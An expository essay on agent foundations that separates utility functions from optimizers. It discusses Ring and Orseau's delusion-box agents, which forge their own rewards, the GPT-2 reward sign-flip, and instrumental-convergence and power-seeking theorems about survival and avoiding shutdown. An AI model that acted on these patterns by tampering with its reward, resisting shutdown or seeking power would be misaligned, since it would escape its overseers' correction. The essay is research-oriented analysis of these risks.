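# How an agent's utility function differs from the optimizer that maximises it, and how freely the two combine

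## The two parts of an agent: what it values and how it chooses

In decision theory and in agent foundations (the study of what agents are and how they choose), an agent is something that acts in an environment and whose actions favour some outcomes over others. People and chess programs can both be agents. A standard description divides an agent into two parts, a utility function and an optimizer. The utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The optimizer is the procedure that takes a utility function and selects actions. This division resembles Hume's earlier separation of desire from belief, and it raises the question of whether any utility function can go with any optimizer, or whether some ways of choosing come with particular values.

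### Utility and expected utility

If every action led to one known outcome, a ranking of outcomes would be enough to act on. Under uncertainty it falls short, and Briggs shows why with an umbrella in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. A walker can take the umbrella or leave it at home, and the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while lugging the umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given the act:

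EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes the umbrella. If the three utilities change from 5, 0 and 10 to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but the walker now leaves the umbrella at home, because leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it yields 4. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

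The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change any choice, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot it is. So U and 3U + 7 describe the same values, and two utility functions describe different values only if no such rescaling turns one into the other. Utility also need not measure money, pleasure or self-interest. For example, a parent who would rather die than let their child die has a utility function that ranks the child's death below their own.

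### World models and policies

The walker's probabilities are part of a world model, which is the agent's beliefs about how the world works and what each action would lead to. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that researchers apply the term to learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together. Zhu defines it broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it more narrowly, as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that the environment moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. If the next state depends only on the present state and the action, such a model is enough to work out the consequences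 of any plan, one step at a time.

A policy is the complete rule for what the agent does in each situation. Zhu writes it as a map from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to probabilities over the next action. It covers situations that never come up, so an observer normally sees only part of it. It also doesn't specify how the agent arrives at its actions. A mathematical function is just a set of input–output pairs (*Behavior versus structure*, an agent-foundations page), so two mechanisms that produce the same pairs realise the same function. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) gives the extreme case of a giant look-up table that lists an action for every sequence of observations. The table could produce all the same actions as a well-performing planner without doing any planning.

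These pieces fit together in one line:

policy = optimizer(utility function)

An optimizer takes a utility function and returns a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, using reward functions, which score states and actions step by step. They model the optimizer as a "planner" p that maps each reward function R to a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, irrationality and bias, so the equation doesn't assume that the agent chooses well. An optimizer in this sense can be lazy or short-sighted, which is one reason why nobody can simply infer an agent's values from its behaviour.

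### Five squares in a row

In a toy example, an agent stands on square 2 of five squares in a row. Utility function A assigns the squares the values 3, 4, 2, 5 and 9, from left to right. Utility function B is 10 − A, so it assigns them 7, 6, 8, 5 and 1, which reverses every preference.

There are also two optimizers. The exhaustive optimizer checks the utility of every square and walks to the one with the highest utility. The hill climber checks only the squares beside it, moves to the better neighbour if that neighbour has higher utility than its current square, and stops when neither does.

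Under A, the exhaustive optimizer finds the 9 and walks to square 5. The hill climber starts on a 4, with a 3 on its left and a 2 on its right, so it stays put. Under B, the exhaustive optimizer finds the 8 and walks to square 3. The hill climber starts on a 6, with a 7 on its left and an 8 on its right, so it steps right to square 3. The neighbours of that square score 6 and 5, so it stops there too.

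| Utility function | Sq. 1 | Sq. 2 | Sq. 3 | Sq. 4 | Sq. 5 | Exhaustive optimizer ends at | Hill climber ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 9 | square 5 | square 2 |
| B = 10 − A | 7 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 1 | square 3 | square 3 |

An agent's behaviour depends on both its utility function and its optimizer. The hill climber with utility function A stops at square 2, but the exhaustive optimizer with A goes to square 5, and the hill climber with B leaves square 2 at once. Someone who sees the agent stay at square 2 might conclude that it likes that square best, when square 5 scores higher and the agent never looked that far.

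The example also shows that two different optimizers can behave identically under one utility function from a given starting point. Under B, both agents take one step right from square 2 and stop, because the best square is one step uphill, whereas under A a dip at square 3 lies between the hill climber and the best square. But the agents' policies still differ under B. If both start on square 1, the hill climber stays there, because square 1 is worth 7 and square 2 only 6, while the exhaustive optimizer walks to square 3.

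### Where the world model belongs

Both optimizers in the example knew where their steps would take them. Suppose instead that the exhaustive optimizer wrongly believes that a wall stands between squares 3 and 4. It then compares only squares 1 to 3, so it picks square 2 under A and square 3 under B, as the hill climber does. The false belief changes its behaviour even though its utility function and search method stay the same, so a two-part description of an agent has to include beliefs in one of the parts.

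Many theorists treat an agent's beliefs as a separate part. Buchak's entry on rivals to expected utility, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a norm that combines the two into a value for each act. Altair's working hypothesis about the structure of agents also has three parts: a planning module proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a representation of the agent's values picks the preferred result. Richens and colleagues note that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and that inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. They show how to derive a world model from a policy and a goal.

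Their theorem bears on where to draw the line between the two parts. It concerns a policy that accepts any goal from a large set, where a goal can be a chain of up to n sub-goals. It assumes only that the policy is competent, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. An algorithm offers the agent either-or goals and records which branch it pursues. Each choice indicates which branch is more likely to succeed, and from enough of these choices the algorithm reconstructs the environment's transition probabilities, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The choices of optimal agents that care only about the immediate result of their first action do not reveal these probabilities. The original proof assumes a fully observed environment and a deterministic policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability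 and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments, stochastic policies and less general agents.

Richens and colleagues use "agent" for anything that accepts a goal and returns behaviour, which makes it an optimizer in the vocabulary above. Read that way, their theorem means that an optimizer that works well for many far-reaching goals contains a world model, whether or not anybody built one in as a separate component. That is a good reason to count the two together, so from here on "optimizer" covers the search method, the decision rule and the world model unless a passage separates them. Armstrong and Mindermann's equation supports the same grouping, because they treat the real environment as given, which means a person's false beliefs about it can only belong to the planner. The drawback is that two agents that search in the same way and differ only in their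 beliefs count as having different optimizers, so the three-part division is better for arguments that depend on beliefs alone.

### Two senses of "optimizer"

Writers in this literature also use the word "optimizer" more loosely. Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of “optimizer”*, distinguishes a system that solves a formal optimisation problem from one that steers its environment. The first kind includes linear-program solvers, which find the numbers that maximise a quantity subject to constraints, and the second includes humans.

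Running an optimisation algorithm and pushing the environment in a consistent direction don't imply each other. If you connected a linear-program solver's output to a robot's motors in some arbitrary way, the solver would still solve its problems, but there would be no reason to expect the robot to head anywhere in particular. Skalse also cites a simple reinforcement-learning agent that keeps a table of how well its actions work out. With experience it comes to push its environment in a consistent direction, though by Skalse's account it runs no internal optimisation algorithm.

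One commenter objected that a solver is a physical machine, so it always rearranges some matter and is really a steering system with a very small domain. Skalse had anticipated this objection with an example of two computers. One solves very large linear programs very quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to prevent people from turning it off. They differ in kind rather than in power, since the first may well be the better solver. This seems right as a classification, but it leaves open whether one kind of system can turn into the other. Skalse criticises a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for not explaining how a powerful search process would become a system that acquires computing resources and removes people who might interrupt it. A reply to the post suggested that training could cause such a change, because it acts on the system from outside and so could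 produce a solver early on and a steering system later.

Another comment describes encoding the dynamics of the world as a logical formula and asking a very strong solver for actions that bring about some goal. If something then carries out those actions, the whole arrangement steers the world toward that goal. This setup adds a world model and a link from answers to actions to the solver. An optimizer needs both before a utility function over outcomes in the world can have any effect on the world.

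Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, draws a closely related distinction, which Demski considers essentially the same as Skalse's but somewhat less sharp. A selection process can try any option, gets a score for each, and is judged only on its final output. A control process gets one run. For example, a heat-seeking missile cannot fly several paths and keep the best, and each correction affects both the result and the corrections it can still make. Hill climbing on the five squares is selection if it is done on a map and only the final recommendation counts, but control if it is done on foot and every step takes effort.

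Strong controllers often use selection internally. A chess program is a controller in the game because it cannot take back a move, but it selects each move by searching through many possible continuations. This search ranks plans by their predicted results, while the agent's success depends on the actual results, so the search is limited by the accuracy of the world model. For example, the exhaustive optimizer with the imaginary wall selects flawlessly among the squares on its map but, under A, ends up 5 points short of the best square. Demski is unsure whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing a system, since a chess program can be analysed either way.

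### Utility functions inside the agent and outside it

A selection process scores options with an explicit utility function, but a controller may not have one. An ordinary thermostat stores a target temperature, but Demski observes that a more complicated thermostat-like device could regulate its surroundings with no single component that represents the target, and that plants appear to work this way. "Utility function" can therefore mean an explicit function that the agent's own machinery uses, or a descriptive one that an observer uses to summarise what the agent does.

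In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score high on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. They contrast the objective a system actually uses with its "behavioral objective", the one an ideal observer would infer from its behaviour. Everything has a behavioural objective, even a bottle cap, because a function can always assign 1 to whatever an object does and 0 to anything else. That function fits the cap's behaviour perfectly but is useless, since it adds nothing to a record of what the cap does.

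The explicit and descriptive functions can differ even when both exist. The hill climber with A uses a function that peaks at square 5. An observer who sees it stay on square 2 and assumes it chooses well will write down a function that peaks at square 2.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences between lotteries are complete, transitive, continuous and unaffected by whatever two lotteries have in common, then there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. This utility function is descriptive, because the proof constructs it from the preferences and doesn't require anything like it to exist inside the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether it also corresponds to something real. According to Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychological realists think utility measures a real quantity such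 as strength of desire, while formalists think it is only a convenient way to represent preferences.

In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) proposes to stop using utility functions to describe what intelligent agents want, and suggests that their goals are more like world models, except that they represent how the agent wants the world to be. An architect with a cathedral in mind has a detailed sense of how its parts should fit together, but may have no answer when asked to weigh some chance of one cathedral against a different chance of another. Ngo thinks this is the wrong question to ask the architect, who works more like one of Demski's controllers and keeps adjusting toward a single ideal. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits to not knowing what a world model is, so the proposal is vaguer than the utility function it would replace. The example is still a problem for both kinds of utility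 function. If the architect truly lacks a preference, rather than being indifferent, then the preferences are incomplete, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction requires complete ones. An optimizer could still take such a goal as its input and return a policy, but the goal would not assign a number to every outcome.

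## One optimizer with different utility functions

One can find out what a utility function contributes to an agent by changing it while keeping the optimizer fixed. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) comes close to doing this in theory. It puts four utility functions into one idealised agent and works out what each version would do if it could tamper with its own senses. Three of the versions would feed themselves false observations, and the fourth mostly would not.

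### Four agents from three equations

The idealised agent is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and that no real computer could run. At each step it takes an action a and receives an observation o. Its history h is the sequence of all its actions and observations so far. Its world model is a prior ρ, which assigns a probability to every program that might be generating its observations. Three equations fix its next action:

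1. aₜ = argmaxₐ vₜ(ha)
2. vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)
3. vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

In Equation 1, the agent picks the action with the highest value. Equation 2 defines an action's value as an average over the observations that might follow it, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Equation 3 defines a history's value as its utility times a weight w, plus the value of the best action from there. This weight, called the horizon function, depends on the current step t and the length |h| of the imagined history, and it sets how much the agent now cares about utility at that later step.

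The prior, the averaging and the maximising belong to the optimizer, and u is the slot for the utility function. Ring and Orseau fill the slot in four ways, and choose a horizon function to go with each:

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Weight w(t, k) on utility at step k |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives as part of each observation | 1 for steps up to m ahead, then 0 |
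| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | 2^(t − k), which halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted its latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | same as the reward-seeker |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | 1 at exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 |

The knowledge-seeker's utility is the least familiar of these. The quantity ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the environments that could have produced the history h. Each surprising observation rules some of them out and so lowers ρ(h), which means that an agent with utility −ρ(h) wants to eliminate as many candidate worlds as it can. (This puts its utilities below 0, outside the range that Ring and Orseau allow, but adding 1 would bring them back without changing any choice.)

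### The delusion box

The agent can cheat by using a "delusion box", which sits between the world and the agent's senses and alters each observation according to a program. The agent writes that program as part of its action, though at first the program passes everything on unchanged. The box represents any shortcut that might let a capable agent score well without doing what its designers intended, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

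The reward-seeker can program the box to show it a reward of 1 for ever. It isn't certain that the box exists, so suppose it gives this a probability of P(DB), and let r̄ be the reward it expects if it leaves an existing box alone. Using the box is then worth more than P(DB) · 1. Leaving it alone is worth less than P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1, because the reward in a world without a box can't exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

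P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91, so an agent that earns more from honest work must be more confident that the box exists before it switches. The actual threshold may be lower, since the derivation assumes that honest work earns a perfect 1 in a world without the box. If honest work earned 0.5 there too, and trying to use a nonexistent box earned nothing, the agent would switch at 1/2.

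The goal-seeker judges success by its observations, so it can use the delusion box to forge the observations that count as success. Each step of delay halves the value of success, which makes forgery attractive when it is faster. If forgery takes f steps and the genuine route takes g, a probability P(DB) above 2^(f − g) that the box exists is enough for the agent to use it. For example, if forgery takes three steps and the genuine route takes ten, the threshold is 1/128, so a probability of one per cent is enough.

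The prediction-seeker often predicts wrongly in a complicated world. Once it assigns more than half its probability to worlds with a box, it sets the box to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly.

The knowledge-seeker gains little from such tricks. It wrote the box's program, so the observations the program generates tell it nothing new about the world outside the box. These observations are consistent with every environment that contains a box, so, unlike real observations, they can't push ρ(h) below the combined probability of those environments.

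All four utility functions, including the knowledge-seeker's, take a history of actions and observations as input. Unlike the knowledge-seeker's, the other three give high scores to histories the agent can write for itself. None of those three agents has malfunctioned, since each follows equations 1 to 3 exactly. Ring and Orseau compare them to drug users, but distinguish the reward-seeker, which needs to forge only its reward and can go on seeing everything else, from the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, which have to replace their observations and so blind themselves.

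These results are less firm than the equations make them look, since Ring and Orseau call them "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than theorems. The statement about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows its true environment, and concludes only that it will not use the box consistently. They expect the learning version to behave similarly, and suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Resistance to one kind of cheating seems weak support for that suggestion, because −ρ(h) gives no weight to anything people care about apart from information.

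### How clean the swap is

The reward-seeker and the prediction-seeker are the only two agents that differ in their utility function u but share the same horizon function w, and both use the box. The most important contrast, between the knowledge-seeker and the other agents, involves changes to both u and w.

The horizon alone can change an agent's behaviour. If the reward-seeker had the knowledge-seeker's weights, it would care only about its reward exactly m steps ahead. It could then plan at every step to switch the box on later, without ever having a reason to do so immediately.

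The weights can count as part of the goal-seeker's utility function, because 2^(t − k) equals 2^t times 2^(−k), and the factor 2^t rescales all its options alike. Its preferences over complete histories therefore stay the same as time passes. This doesn't work for an agent that looks m steps ahead. Each new step gives weight to a moment that had none before, so no single fixed utility function over histories describes that agent.

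A second complication is that, even in this tidy framework, some utility functions include the optimizer's world model, ρ. The prediction-seeker's utility depends on what ρ predicts, and the knowledge-seeker's utility is −ρ(h), so changing either agent's prior also changes its utility function. When Ring and Orseau defined fully informed versions of their agents, they replaced ρ with the true environment in equation 2 but kept ρ in the prediction-seeker's utility, because otherwise the agent would have predicted perfectly and scored 1 whatever it did.

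### Two reversals in working systems

The most drastic swap is to reverse every preference, as utility function B did to A on the five squares. OpenAI once did this to a language model by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. People read four continuations at a time and picked the best. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model r, which scores any continuation y of a text x, and they then used reinforcement learning to train the language model π on

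R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

π₀ is the language model before this training. The logarithm, averaged over π's outputs, is the KL divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀, so the last term penalises drift away from ordinary text. The penalty matters because the raters judged style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on π₀ to keep the text coherent and on topic.

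Then a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. Reversing R as a whole would give −r + β · log(π / π₀), which pays the model for drifting away from natural language, and Ziegler and colleagues note that the usual result of such a flip is incoherent text. This bug, however, reversed the penalty's sign as well. Their description implies that the two reversals cancelled out for that term, so that the model was in effect maximising

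−r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that made the model look for the continuations people would rate worst, though it still had to write natural English. The instructions told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. OpenAI called the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line, would have allowed a rater to stop the run.

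If only the first flip had happened, the researchers would probably have seen nonsense and concluded that training had broken, although the model would have been doing well by its new objective. The second flip kept the part of the objective that made the output intelligible, so the reversal of values was plain to see. (Strictly, the bug reversed the reward that shaped the model, and a trained model need not value its reward.)

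Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, made a similar reversal on purpose and published the result in 2022. Their molecule generator normally penalised predicted toxicity. They made it reward toxicity instead, and it produced 40,000 molecules that met the new target.

Both cases fit the two-part description well. A search that is good at finding the highest score on a scale is just as good at finding the lowest, because negating the scale turns the lowest score into the highest. But reversing an objective is also the easiest way to swap it. The language model's new objective reused everything the reward model had learned about what people dislike. An objective unrelated to human ratings would have needed its own scorer, and neither case shows how hard that would be to build.

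### What different utility functions have in common

Different utility functions can also lead to similar behaviour. Ring and Orseau found this in the second half of their paper, where they let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeker with a delusion box has an endless supply of reward as long as its code stays intact. In a simplified case, only a "simpleton" program that always receives zero reward can replace that code. The fully informed reward-seeker then behaves exactly like a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is in place and 0 otherwise.

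The prediction-seeker ends up close to this as well. None of the four utility functions includes survival, but the goal-seeker might still look for a safe place to use its box, which it could secure by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The knowledge-seeker needs its code intact to keep choosing well, though survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) builds on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro to state a general version of this pattern. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal as a means. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so these instrumental goals are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom names five: staying in existence, keeping one's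 final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

An agent has a reason to survive whether its goal is to calculate digits of pi or to count grains of sand, because it can do more for that goal next year if it still exists. Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to acquire resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to keep checking the count, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

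Bostrom attaches several conditions to this thesis. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain once it has attached itself permanently to a rock and has less need for it. An agent without cheap technology may find that extra resources aren't worth acquiring. The thesis also depends on the optimizer, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that something would be useful. And it predicts what kinds of things agents will pursue, but not how.

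The instrumental convergence thesis has a gap, however, because things can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes this distinction. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, out of concern for other people, fairness and the law. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) makes the same distinction. Being a billionaire would be useful to Gallow, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by stopping to gather resources.

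This objection seems right, and it matters for the division between utility function and optimizer. The environment largely determines whether something would help an agent, but whether it is worth what the agent would give up for it depends on everything else the agent values, and therefore on the utility function.

### Counting goals in Pac-Man

If the pull towards survival comes from the environment, we should be able to measure it by counting how many utility functions lead an optimizer to survive. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) does this with a small example from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either an apple or a cherry. The example assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order. The table shows what three kinds of optimizer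 do with each assignment. The maximiser takes the outcome with the highest utility, the minimiser takes the one with the lowest, and the satisficer picks at random among all outcomes with a utility of at least 3.

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Maximiser | Minimiser | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | dies | survives | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | dies | survives | 0.5 |
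| 5 | 10 | 0 | survives | survives | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | survives | survives | 0.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | survives | dies | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | survives | dies | 1 |

The maximiser dies under two of the six assignments and survives under four. The minimiser also survives under four, because minimising u is the same as maximising −u, and reversing all six assignments only reorders the list. So a sign error like OpenAI's would change which utility functions lead Pac-Man into the ghost, but not how many. The satisficer tends less strongly towards survival, favouring it in two cases and being evenly balanced in the other four.

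Turner and Tadepalli trace the pattern to a property they call retargetability. Let θ be the parameter that steers a decision procedure, such as its utility function, and let p(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome in the set X. Let A contain death and B contain the apple and the cherry. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if one fixed permutation φ, applied to θ, always turns a preference for A into a preference for B, so that p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ) whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ).

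There may be several such permutations. For the maximiser, death's utility can be swapped with either the apple's or the cherry's. A procedure is n-fold retargetable if it has n such permutations, they yield only parameters that the procedure allows, and they never turn two death-favouring parameters into the same survival-favouring one. By the theorem, at least n times as many permutations of any given θ then favour B over A as favour A over B.

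The proof counts parameters. Each parameter that favours A yields n parameters that favour B, and none of these is produced twice, so at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. In Pac-Man, n is 2. The assignment (10, 5, 0) yields (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10), and (10, 0, 5) yields (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10). The four resulting assignments are all those under which Pac-Man survives.

The ratio can be much larger than two to one. Suppose an agent plays Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game with many rooms, and its utility depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, and n is at least the ratio of the two numbers, rounded down. A maximiser therefore leaves the first room under all but a small share of the permutations.

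This holds only if the optimizer is good enough. Turner and Tadepalli point out that DQN, a deep reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to learn to leave the game's first room, so no reward function can retarget it to the world outside. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that does explore the game, can probably be retargeted. They speculate that stronger training methods will generally be easier to retarget, because methods are useful when people can point them at many different tasks. If they are right, changing the utility function has more effect on a strong optimizer's final results and less on the steps it takes first.

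### What the count leaves out

A procedure can be retargetable even if its choices don't respond to the agent's utility function. One that ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random satisfies the definition. It avoids death with probability 2/3 whatever θ is, so death is never the more likely result and no permutation is needed to reverse that. A procedure that always picks the apple qualifies for the same reason. A procedure that always picks death does not, because no permutation changes its choice. The theorem covers many ways of choosing partly because retargetability is a weak condition.

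The count also depends on how one divides up the outcomes, even if Pac-Man's situation stays the same. If the apple and the cherry count as a single outcome, "fruit", there are two ways to assign two different utilities, and one of them favours death. If the fruits are counted separately, and so is death by each of the original game's four ghosts, then four of the six outcomes are deaths, and a maximiser dies under two thirds of the permutations.

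Thorstad uses this point to object to an earlier theorem by Turner and others, which Turner and Tadepalli generalise. The earlier theorem implies that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown is a single state with no way out and the alternatives offer more states to visit. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

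One response is to accept this, but then designers could deal with the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Thorstad has more sympathy for the other response, that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly. But this response gives up the assumption that every permutation of the utilities is equally relevant, and the original argument about shutdown also depends on that assumption.

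Turner and Tadepalli show that the choice of what to permute matters just as much. Suppose that the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless the first move is down. If the utilities belong to the moves themselves, the theorem implies that at least four times as many permutations lead the player to choose one of the other four moves as to choose "down". If the utilities belong to outcomes later in the game, most permutations lead the player to stay alive, and therefore to move down. Because the two predictions are opposite, the theorem gives guidance only if one already knows whether an agent cares about its actions or about their consequences. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying and less useful in practice.

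These majorities can also form a cycle rather than a ranking. Suppose a procedure prefers X to Y to Z in one case, Y to Z to X in a second, and Z to X to Y in a third, and the three cases are equally common. The procedure then prefers X to Y in two cases out of three, Y to Z in two, and Z to X in two.

The theorem's most important limitation is that it counts permutations of a utility function without showing how likely an agent is to have each one. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, and values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a utility function that favours robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but makes Thorstad hardly any more likely to commit a crime. That likelihood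 depends on how people, or artificial agents, come by their values, which the theorem doesn't model. The four-to-two majority for survival reflects Pac-Man's options, and it predicts what an agent will do only if the six assignments are about equally likely.

### Goals drawn at random

We can supply the missing probabilities by assuming that an agent's utility function is drawn at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses this assumption to represent complete ignorance about an agent's final goals. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, leave every range of utility functions possible, and have zero probability of giving every outcome the same utility. Tarsney measures an agent's power by its available "lotteries", the probability distributions over final outcomes that it could bring about through its choice of plan.

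If one position offers every lottery that another offers and others too, an agent with a random utility function is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Survival can meet the first condition. If a surviving agent could get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, survival offers everything that death does and usually more. The same goes for free information, since an agent can always ignore what it learns.

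Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Such an agent leans towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave less to chance or offer more options later. Gallow finds no tendency towards survival, resources, technology or intelligence as such. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour each over the other.

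The two results can be reconciled. Tarsney's argument about survival applies when an agent can stay alive without giving anything up or ruling anything out, and Tarsney acknowledges that options this easy to compare are rare. In most real decisions an agent gives something up to survive, and then neither set of lotteries contains the other.

An agent isn't always more likely to choose the branch with more options. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to a single lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the upper lottery with the chances of outcomes 1 and 2 swapped. The agent still goes down only if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1, which is a 50–50 chance, because the second lottery helps only an agent that would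 have gone down anyway.

Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. The proof compares two kinds of control. For example, with four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent eliminate any single outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other position lets the agent raise any single outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

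Suppose an agent can choose between a position that lets it eliminate one of four outcomes and a position that lets it boost one. An agent that is easy to please, with utility 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, wants to eliminate the bad one, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that is hard to please, with utility 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, wants to boost the good one, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position gives more power for every purpose, so predicting the choice requires some knowledge of the agent's likely utility function.

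Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would be in the best possible position for every utility function, however easy or hard it is to satisfy. Near-absolute power comes close to this, so Tarsney expects the convergence results to be most informative about agents with a good chance of achieving it. They are less informative about agents in a crowded world, where even the strongest can't control very much and where seeking power carries great risks and rules out some attractive alternatives, such as a quiet private life.

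## One utility function with different optimizers

The opposite experiment keeps the utility function fixed and changes the optimizer. Suppose an agent has 100 options, and its utility function gives each one a different whole-number score from 1 to 100. Five optimizers could work from these scores:

- The maximiser takes the option with the highest score.
- The quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth, which means the ten options that score 91 to 100.
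- Best-of-nine draws nine different options at random and takes the best of them.
- The satisficer picks at random among the options that score at least 60.
- The random picker ignores the scores.

Their average scores are 100, 95.5, 90.9, 80 and 50.5. All five agents have the same utility function, so the differences come entirely from how they choose.

### When the top score is wrong

Now suppose a designer tried to write scores that match what they want, but the option that scores 100 is really worth −1,000 to them. The other 99 scores are correct. The agents use only the scores, so they choose exactly as before.

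| Optimizer | Mean score | Chance of picking the top-scored option | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 100 | 1 | −1,000 |
| Quantilizer (top tenth) | 95.5 | 1/10 | −14.5 |
| Best-of-nine | 90.9 | 9/100 | −8.1 |
| Satisficer (at least 60) | 80 | 1/41 | 53.2 |
| Random picker | 50.5 | 1/100 | 39.5 |

On average, each agent loses 1,100 points times its chance of picking the bad option. A stronger optimizer picks the highest-scoring options more often, so it loses more when one of those scores is too high. The maximiser does worse than the random picker when the top score is more than 50 points too high. The quantilizer does worse only when the error exceeds 500 points, and the satisficer only when it exceeds 2,050. The satisficer does best here because it uses the 99 correct scores without relying heavily on any single score.

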